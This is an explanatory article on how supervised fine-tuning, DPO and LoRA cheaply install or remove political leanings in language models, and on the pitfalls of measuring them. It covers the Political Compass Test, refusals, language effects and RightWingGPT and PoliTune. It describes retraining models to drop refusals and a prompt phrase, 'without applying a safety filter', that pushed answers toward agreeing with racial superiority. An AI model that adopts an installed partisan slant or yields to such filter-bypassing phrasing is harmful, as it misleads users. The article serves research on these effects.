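# How cheaply fine-tuning installs or removes political and national values in language models

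## How a language model is trained and retrained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word comes next. Developers train it on examples, which shape how it responds to all questions, including political ones. When a user asks about immigration, abortion or the status of Taiwan, one model may argue a side while another refuses to discuss the matter. Developers can later change these responses through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers have fine-tuned models to argue for the American left or right, and one company retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Fine-tuning a small model can take a few thousand examples and one graphics card. The stages of training help explain why so few examples can change a model's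 answers so much.

### Pretraining and the base model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Nobody labels the text as true or false, or as decent or vile, so pretraining rewards accurate prediction of whatever people wrote.

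Most companies keep their pretraining data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining data for the institute's models of that name contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of them, and most of the rest come from academic PDFs and computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The team removed spam, adult pages, duplicates and non-English web pages, then gave extra weight to science and software pages because that raised scores on its tests. Choices like these can tilt a model politically without anyone intending it. For example, an English-only collection probably contains much more argument from the United States than from China.

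This stage produces a base model, which mostly continues documents rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from a large base model made by Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a note about the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gives Bush's name and his dates in office, and stops. A base model given the first lines of a union leaflet or a libertarian blog likewise tends to continue the text, whatever its politics.

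Olmo 3's developers add a shorter stage at the end of base training, called midtraining, on another 100 billion tokens. By their own labels, more than half of that material is synthetic. It includes sample instructions with answers, and worked reasoning from other companies' models. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of machine-written text, some of it in the voice of an assistant, which complicates any claim that its values come from human text.

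### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining and shapes how a model answers. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be verified, as in mathematics and programming. Political opinions cannot be verified this way, so supervised and preference fine-tuning matter most here.

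Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs, each made of a request and an example answer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write its objective this way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collection. The minus sign makes the loss low when the probability is high, and training lowers the loss. Because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A token that the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss and one assigned 1% adds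 4.6, so the least probable tokens have the most influence on how the weights change.

SFT rewards a model for imitating example answers. If an example answer defends a border wall, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to defend the wall in those words. The formula has no term that marks an answer as one to avoid.

Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts for the chat version of Olmo 3. They sort the prompts into chat, mathematics, coding, science, safety and several other categories, none of which is for political opinion. About 302,000 prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and about 110,000 fall under safety. Any influence this stage has on how the model handles politics comes mostly from material the developers collected for other purposes.

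Building a good general assistant takes two million prompts, but changing one trait can take far fewer. Lambert writes that a few thousand examples are enough to alter a model substantially, although he warns that gains from so small a set often fail to carry over to harder skills. The choice of examples can also matter more than their number. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites a case in which 9,000 sample conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a public collection.

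### Preference optimization

Developers usually follow SFT with preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In the early work, the people marking answers were a narrow group, which *Large Language Models* lists among the method's limitations.

The older technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs. For each answer $y$ it takes a ratio of two probabilities:

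$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

On top, as before, stands the probability that the model in training gives to the answer. The new term below it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as SFT left it. A ratio above 1 means that training has made the answer likelier. The loss compares the ratios of the two answers in a pair:

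$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss drops to 0.63. Training continues in that direction, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

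The reference model enters through a piece of algebra. RLHF's goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, has a known best solution. If $\rho^*$ is the same ratio worked out for that ideal model, then

$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward $r$, while $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

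$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same request. DPO then treats the change in each answer's probability, relative to the reference model, as its reward.

Raw probabilities would be a poor substitute because each extra token multiplies in another number below 1, so a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, whatever its politics. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes most of that effect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the comparison also limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, without a separate penalty in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues explain that RLHF needs such a limit to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve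 variety in the answers. The limit is also useful to someone who wants to change a model's politics without changing its grammar or general knowledge.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both, but lowers the rejected one more. The lost probability may shift to answers that aren't in the training data. On a political question, a model might therefore move away from the unwanted position without adopting the wanted one.

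The two answers in a pair must also differ clearly. When Ettinger and colleagues rebuilt an older set of pairs with answers mostly from strong models, the new set did no better than the old one. Scores rose once they deliberately made the rejected answers worse. Partisan pairs already have this contrast. In one pair from *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024), made for a right-leaning model, the preferred answer attributes "a multitude of devastating consequences" to President Biden's policies, and the rejected answer attributes a multitude of positive ones to them.

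### LoRA, quantization and the single graphics card

Pretraining takes far more time and data than the training that follows it. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost as $2.75 million at market rates. The gap in data is even wider. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

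Even so, ordinary fine-tuning of a large model needs costly hardware, because it updates every weight and must keep several working numbers in memory for each. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around most of this. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction beside it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

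$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers entering that part of the model and $h$ is the list coming out.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size, holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original. But the low rank also limits the correction to shifting the output along 16 independent directions out of 4,096.

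Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add the correction to the original weights, and can later subtract it to recover the original model. With GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and stored the correction in 35 megabytes. A rank of one or two was enough for some tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, but this leaves open how many directions a change of political outlook would need.

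A model with 8 billion weights would, in the same proportions, need about 55 gigabytes of memory for full fine-tuning and 16 with LoRA, compared with the 24 gigabytes on a good consumer graphics card. These estimates don't include the memory for the text itself.

Quantization shrinks a model further by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so each weight is rounded to one of them. Many people run downloaded models in this form. Rounding slightly alters all the weights, along with any changes fine-tuning made to them, so a quantized copy may not behave quite like the version its developers tested.

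### Where the examples come from, and who can use them

Developers now rarely write thousands of example answers by hand. They have another model produce them, and training on that output is called distillation. For Olmo 3's chat model, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older example answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and took many of their preferred answers from Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Agiza and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 write both sides of their partisan pairs. Distillation makes data cheap, but it can pass on the first model's slant, or the topics it avoids, along with its skill.

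Fine-tuning a model requires access to its weights. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can retrain it with LoRA on any examples, without asking permission. The developer cannot recall the copies. Users of a closed model can reach it only through its maker's servers. They can give it instructions, but they can fine-tune it only while the maker sells that service, and only on data the maker accepts.

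Researchers can learn little about where a model's views came from by studying its published weights alone. They also need the training data and saved copies of the weights from each stage of training, and a few developers release both. *Represented but misread* (2026) used such copies of Olmo and of Apertus, a Swiss model, to follow changes from the base model through each step of post-training.

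A partisan fine-tuning dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining data. Five thousand examples of 300 tokens each come to 1.5 million tokens, about one four-millionth of what Olmo 3 was pretrained on. We can conclude little from this ratio alone, because pretraining text includes arguments for every side of a question, while a fine-tuning set can include arguments for just one. Still, if a few thousand examples can reverse a model's politics, that raises the question of how firmly pretraining on human text had established its values.

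## What counts as a political value in a model, and how it is measured

A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning reversed a model's politics must choose what to measure before and after. There are several options even for a single political question, because training can change the answer's position, the facts it includes, or whether the model answers at all.

### Stance, refusal, framing and knowledge

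Suppose a user asks whether the government should cap rents. The model's stance is whether its answer is for, against or neutral. Refusal means declining to answer, which a model may do on some topics and not on others. Framing is the choice of facts and words. For example, two neutral answers may differ in framing because one focuses on evicted tenants and the other on apartments that developers never built. Knowledge is what the model can state correctly, such as which cities have capped rents and what happened afterwards.

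Fine-tuning can change a model's political positions, refusals, omissions or factual knowledge without changing the others. A model trained to argue for landlords may still give an accurate history of rent caps. A model that stops refusing a topic may produce facts it had learned in pretraining, which a user could easily mistake for new knowledge. Researchers therefore need a separate test for each. They can classify positions, count refusals, check answers against a list of facts that a full account would include, and quiz the model on facts.

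Refusals also make a model's other political values hard to measure, because a model that refuses nearly every question may lean either way or not at all. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked leading models to vote on Swiss referendums. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in the main test, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

### A value as an average of stances

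Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers, and one answer is weak evidence. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average stance over many questions and answers:

$$v(T) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(a_{ij},\; b_{ij},\; c_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $n$ is the number of questions about it, and $k$ is the number of answers the model gives to each. For answer $j$ to question $i$, $a_{ij}$, $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are the probabilities that the answer supports the topic, stays neutral or opposes it. The value is therefore a list of three numbers that add up to 1.

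The questions must call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as the current rate of immigration. Bhatia and colleagues took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

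An invented example with three questions about immigration shows the arithmetic:

| Question | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we admit more foreign nurses? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Should we issue fewer student visas? | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Is immigration good for small towns? | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.4** | **0.1** |

The stances are toward immigration, so an answer that argues against cutting student visas counts as support. If the averages after fine-tuning are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, support has fallen by 0.3 and opposition has risen by 0.4. Bhatia and colleagues call such a difference the drift magnitude.

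A model that always backs foreign nurses and always opposes student visas gets the same average score as one that picks a side at random on both, so researchers also need to look at individual questions. The scheme also has no category for refusals. If the judge counts them as neutral, training that only stops a model from refusing will look like a loss of neutrality. Because the scheme records only stance, it doesn't detect bias in an answer that takes no side but selects its facts from one.

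### The Political Compass Test

Many studies use a ready-made questionnaire instead. The Political Compass Test, a website quiz from 2001, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores from -10 to +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

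The website keeps its scoring formula secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random answer sheets. Of the test's statements, 18 count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score, and one, about monopolies, toward neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on one statement moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, or the social score by 0.47.

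The formula gives odd results for a model that ignores the statements. Random answers average out to the center of both axes, so a score near zero may come from a moderate model or from one that cannot follow the questions. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look authoritarian. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they receive.

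Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the best-known case against the Political Compass Test. They found 12 earlier studies that had used it on language models, 10 of which instructed the model to pick one of the four options. They gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Four never picked an option, and no model picked one for more than 76% of the statements.

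They then read 100 of the answers that had not picked one of the four options. In 95, the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion, yet only 6 were refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one side. At least 17 answers must therefore have said the model could not express an opinion and still argued for one side. A four-option form cannot record that slant in framing.

Forcing the models to choose also caused problems. Some of Meta's Llama 2 models picked an option when told to, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. Small changes of wording also changed the answers. Röttger and colleagues found that a model from the French company Mistral had an economic score of -6.0 when asked how it "perceives" each statement and -3.6 when asked for its "perspective". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral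 when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. For both models, the two scores furthest apart differed by more than the scores the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Defenders of the test can reply that a model's broad direction is more stable than its exact position, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the test on the ground that models lean the same way on a range of other questionnaires. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) cites an audit of 26 models in which 96.3% of placements fell in that quarter. But models could also lean the same way on questionnaires because they have similar habits in answering them.

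Debevc and colleagues tried to separate politics from such habits. They tested eight newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families with 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. They also reversed the order of the options to cancel any preference for an option's place in the list. The larger models still leaned left and libertarian. In the largest Gemma, 71% of the economic answers leaned left, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The smallest Gemma scored exactly at chance, so its place near the center was due to noise.

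Even with these precautions, one sentence in the prompt could change the result a great deal. Some prompts included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option, that instruction was associated with a more authoritarian score in all 12 versions tested, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. On average, it raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by more than one step on the four-step scale. This makes it hard to treat the resulting score as a measure of the model's own politics.

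### Neutral training also moves the score

This sensitivity matters for any study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned small versions of four open-weight models: Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3. They quantized the models to four bits and trained them with LoRA at a rank of 16. For each of four tasks, they trained one copy of the model on neutral text and another on political text, which made eight datasets:

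| Task | Neutral text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Movie reviews | News articles labeled left, right or center |
| Conversation | General chat | US voters' political conversations with language models |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarization | Scientific papers | Political news |

Kamal and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to each original model and its eight fine-tuned copies, using Röttger and colleagues' ten wordings and eight combinations of text-generation settings. This should have produced 2,880 results, but some copies did not answer all the statements. Discarding those tests left 2,693 results.

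The wording and the fine-tuning affected the scores, but the settings for generating text made little difference. Four models, four tasks and two scores give 32 comparisons for each kind of fine-tuning text. By the paper's count, neutral text shifted the score significantly in 26 of them, and political text in 24. Neutral text sometimes had the larger effect. Mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points, while political questions and answers moved it by 0.4. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for summaries of political news.

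Kamal and colleagues repeated the exercise with 8 Values, a similar quiz that gives four scores. Neutral text produced a significant shift in 45 of 64 comparisons, and political text did so in 52. A check on a smaller Llama model, with and without quantization, showed the same broad pattern. They generally trained each model only once on each dataset, so their thousands of tests show that those particular copies shifted, but not how much a second training run on the same text would have differed.

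Kamal and colleagues found that scores shifted about as often after training on neutral text as after training on political text. They conclude that political content makes no difference to the shift, but this is broader than their figures support, because the size and direction of the shift often depended on the text. In Gemma, for example, movie reviews moved the social score by about 0.4 points, and news articles moved it 2 points the other way. When they directly compared copies trained on neutral text with copies trained on political text, many of the differences were significant.

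The paper's appendix shows that most of the political datasets did not promote one side. The news articles came from left, right and center, and the model was trained to label them rather than argue for them. The news summaries and question sessions were about politics in general. Only the voters' conversations had a known tilt, since support for the right fell during them. The experiment does not contradict studies such as PoliTune, which train a model on one side's arguments, because a dataset that covers politics from several sides does not consistently push a model toward any of them.

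Studies of partisan fine-tuning need a neutral control. Suppose training on 5,000 right-wing answers moves a model's economic score 4 points to the right, and training on 5,000 recipes in the same format moves it 3 points to the right. If the effects simply add up, the political content accounts for only 1 point. Training another copy on matching left-wing answers also helps, because any effect of the format should move both copies in the same direction.

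Kamal and colleagues left open why neutral text has this effect. Training on a narrow task may change how a model fills in forms. If the model becomes more inclined to pick the first option, or to agree, its political score changes too. Alternatively, the model's political answers may be so unstable that unrelated training changes them. Kamal and colleagues lean toward doubting the test, arguing that a person's politics would not change after reading mathematical formulas. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because both of its measures were multiple-choice quizzes. They would have needed to ask the same models open questions as well.

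### Open questions and real decisions

Later work uses prompts closer to what users ask. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks a model five direct questions about each social media post by a politician, such as whether it agrees with the post or supports it. The model also writes a reply and a comment, which tests whether its stance holds without a direct question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewords and reframes each issue several times and checks whether the answers are consistent.

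Open questions can also mislead. IssueBench, an earlier test set, inserts political topics into templates taken from real requests for writing help. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) extended it to requests for information and opinions, then compared the templates with prompts that another model had written to resemble real ones. Three models judged each response by majority vote, on a scale from -2 for one side to +2 for the other.

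Questions meant to be neutral gave different results depending on whether they came from templates or were worded more naturally. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, leaned toward urgent action by 1.63 points when it answered templated requests for information about climate change, compared with 0.39 points for the more natural prompts. The templates asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which already implies that a response is needed. Across all topics, answers to neutral templates were 0.48 points from the middle on average, compared with 0.07 for the natural prompts.

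A model's measured lean also depends on whether the user asks for an argument or for information. When asked to write texts in favor of restricting immigration, GPT-5.4 mini produced answers that leaned toward restriction by 0.85 points. When asked for information in questions slanted the same way, it stayed almost exactly in the middle. But when the questions were slanted in favor of immigration, its informational answers leaned that way by 0.78 points. Chalkidis concludes that requests for essays mostly measure whether a model follows instructions. The uneven response to slanted questions is better evidence of a lean, because the user hasn't told the model which side to take.

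Barmettler compared models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on referendums. On questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, 66 models tended to agree most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Most were now closest to parties of the center or center-right, and their positions on the questionnaire did not predict their votes. xAI's Grok voted no on 45 of the 48. It rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, which suggests a tendency to vote against change.

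The final comparison included only eight models, so the lack of a link between questionnaire answers and votes is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The votes may also reflect knowledge of the results as much as political stance. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referendums, held between 2021 and 2026. Many of the results were probably in its training data, so it may have recalled some outcomes instead of weighing the proposals.

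A gap between questionnaires and other behavior also appears outside politics. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured general values, such as benevolence and the desire for power, in eight open-weight models. Two standard questionnaires gave similar rankings of each model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. When the researchers instead ranked the values by the probability each model assigned to various replies to everyday requests, the correlation with the questionnaire rankings was only about 0.3.

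One reason may be that the models could usually identify which value a questionnaire item measured, but could almost never do so for the everyday replies. When Song and colleagues told models to act as a right-wing person, their questionnaire answers changed in much the same way that right-wing Europeans' values differ from other people's. The results for the everyday replies changed in roughly the opposite direction. The researchers supplied these replies rather than having the models write them, so they only partly represent real conversations. Still, a model fine-tuned to answer questionnaires like a conservative might give users much the same advice as before.

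### The same model in another language

Most of these tests are in English, and the results do not always hold in other languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5 scored -5.7 on the economic axis in English and -0.9 in French. The newer GPT-5.2 moved in the opposite direction, from -5.7 to -7.4. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five changed order between English and another language, although some of those pairs had nearly equal scores to begin with.

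Poor translation could explain such differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with new machine translations and found mostly the same pattern. Rewording the statements had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right in Spanish, and its shift in French remained but was smaller on the economic axis. On a different political quiz, other models shifted.

The size of the language effect varies between studies. Debevc and colleagues found typical shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points across 14 languages, which left the models in roughly the same region of the chart. In Barmettler's referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model only half the time. Weeber and colleagues found few differences between five Western European languages when they used statements from voting advice websites. A researcher who fine-tunes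 a model in English therefore cannot assume that its French answers have changed by the same amount, or that they matched the English ones before.

### When the answers conflict

Suppose a model ticks "strongly agree" beside "The rich are too highly taxed", then writes an essay calling for higher taxes on them. If the user asked for that essay, the two responses don't contradict each other, because the essay shows only that the model can argue for a position on request. The tick is the only evidence of the model's stance, and it is weak evidence because a change of wording can easily reverse such an answer.

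If the user asked only what to think about taxes on the rich, the model's ticked answer and its open-ended answer do conflict. Bhatia and colleagues' measure would record opposition to lower taxes, because it uses open questions and excludes ticked answers. A researcher who mixed both formats in equal numbers might get 0.5 for support, 0 for neutral and 0.5 for opposition, which would make the model look undecided even though it is consistent within each format. Reporting the two formats separately avoids this.

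Fine-tuning on right-wing answers can change a model's questionnaire answers while the model still argues for higher taxes whenever users ask an open question. In that case, the training has not changed the stance most users would see. If the open answers change too, a researcher can ask for essays on both sides. A model that still writes a good case for higher taxes has kept its knowledge of the arguments. If it now refuses or writes a weak one, the training may have affected more than its stance, and a factual quiz can help show whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

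## Installing partisan views with small datasets

Chatbots tend to lean left when researchers ask them about politics, so an obvious test of partisan fine-tuning is to make one lean right. In early 2023, David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand did this for less than $300. In later experiments, researchers used open-weight models, trained left-leaning copies for comparison, and checked whether training on one subject or in one language changed a model's answers in others.

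### RightWingGPT and its counterparts

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and 14 placed it on the left. He then fine-tuned Davinci, a closely related OpenAI model, to give right-leaning answers, and named the result RightWingGPT. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of these models, so he used the company's paid fine-tuning service.

The data began with 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and a set of longer answers to political questions. Rozado's brief gives 224 longer answers, but *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread that reprints his original announcement, gives 489. Rozado picked the answers by hand, drawing on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. Another OpenAI model then reworded the questions and answers until there were 5,282 pairs, so each hand-picked answer appeared in different words six to nine times on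 average, depending on which count is right. The $300 covered the computing for trials, training and testing, but not the work of choosing the answers.

Rozado wanted the model's answers to reflect a kind of conservatism that favors traditional families, Christian values, low taxes and larger defense budgets, and accepts some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. After training, the model scored right of center on quizzes that he had kept out of the training data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because political quizzes cover many of the same issues in much the same form, so training on one quiz's questions about abortion and taxes prepares a model well for the next. Rozado also invited several people to chat with the model, and all of them found its political answers right-leaning.

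His next experiment had a better design. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one toward the left, one toward the right and one toward a position that tries to combine the two:

| Model | Main published sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
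| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Each dataset also included answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to write from the desired point of view. Rozado trained the models for two epochs. He doesn't report what the training cost, but the datasets were several times larger than the one he used in 2023.

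On four two-axis political quizzes, RightWingGPT scored as right-leaning, LeftWingGPT moved left, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the center. Seven other quizzes gave similar results. All three models started from the same model and were fine-tuned through the same service, so the kind of shift that Kamal and colleagues found after neutral training cannot easily explain the differences between them.

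Rozado attributes DepolarizingGPT's central score to moderate answers rather than a mix of left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. Base models also scored near the center, but their answers were often incoherent, and their scores were hard to tell apart from those of random answers.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested the left-wing and right-wing models on open writing as well as quizzes. Rozado had many models write thousands of policy recommendations for the United States and comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labeled the politics of the recommendations and the tone of the comments. Both fine-tuned models mostly recommended policies that matched their intended politics, and both wrote more warmly about public figures on their own side. When Rozado combined these measures with the quizzes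 and a vocabulary test, the two models scored as more politically slanted than any ordinary chatbot in the study.

The vocabulary test gave a less even result. Rozado listed 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use far more, such as "balanced budget". LeftWingGPT clearly favored the Democratic phrases, but RightWingGPT favored the Republican ones only slightly, even though its recommendations were clearly conservative. LeftWingGPT may be more partisan. Rozado also suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case even a conservative text would contain many of them.

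### Preference pairs on one graphics card

For PoliTune, Agiza and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, on a single Nvidia A40 graphics card instead of using OpenAI's service.

The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social, a social media platform with a conservative audience, and the left-leaning posts came from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion weights, rated each post from 0 to 3 for how clearly it expressed the intended ideology, then wrote a request that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for supervised fine-tuning.

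Training on these examples moved the models in the intended directions, but social media posts make poor example answers. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one of the retrained models agreed but gave a reason to disagree: "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." Training on the posts without requests attached hardly produced the intended lean.

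Agiza and colleagues then had the larger model write new answers in a consistent style, one left-leaning and one right-leaning for each request. With DPO and LoRA, they used 2,800 of these pairs to train toward the right and 2,300 to train toward the left. Each update to the weights drew on 64 pairs, so one pass through the right-leaning set took only 44 updates. The right-leaning pairs moved both models to the right, and the left-leaning pairs moved Llama 3 to the left. The main evidence that Mistral moved left is a handful of sample answers from copies trained on the social media examples. The left-leaning copy called public education a fundamental right, and the right-leaning one called it "a joke".

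For one of their two measures, GPT-4 scored the model's answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). They say the score is based on five prompts, but the published list repeats one. The four distinct prompts cover the model's views on the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and its own ideology. All four are about loyalty to a side rather than policy, so a model that had learned only to praise Trump and call itself conservative could score close to 20 while still recommending a higher minimum wage. The prompts also stay close to the training data, which came from partisan social media, so they cannot show whether the lean extends to subjects that the training pairs never mention. A high score could also come from either a good argument or a slogan.

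The other measure, the Political Compass Test, covers more policy, but it scores only a model's agreement with each statement, not its reasons. In one sample, a Llama 3 model trained on preference pairs strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view more common on the right, but defended it as a way of "promoting a more equitable economy". Still, on both measures, training on the two sets of pairs moved copies of Llama 3 in opposite directions.

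The amount of text involved was very small. If each of the 2,800 right-leaning pairs is assumed to contain 400 tokens, the whole set comes to about 1.1 million tokens. Meta reports that it pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. The ratio is

$$\frac{2{,}800 \times 400}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one token in 13 million. If pretraining had run at a steady pace for a year, the same pace would have covered the partisan pairs in under two and a half seconds.

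This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of those 15 trillion tokens have nothing to do with American politics. If one token in a thousand does, that leaves 15 billion political tokens, still about 13,000 times as many as in the pairs.

### From one topic to others

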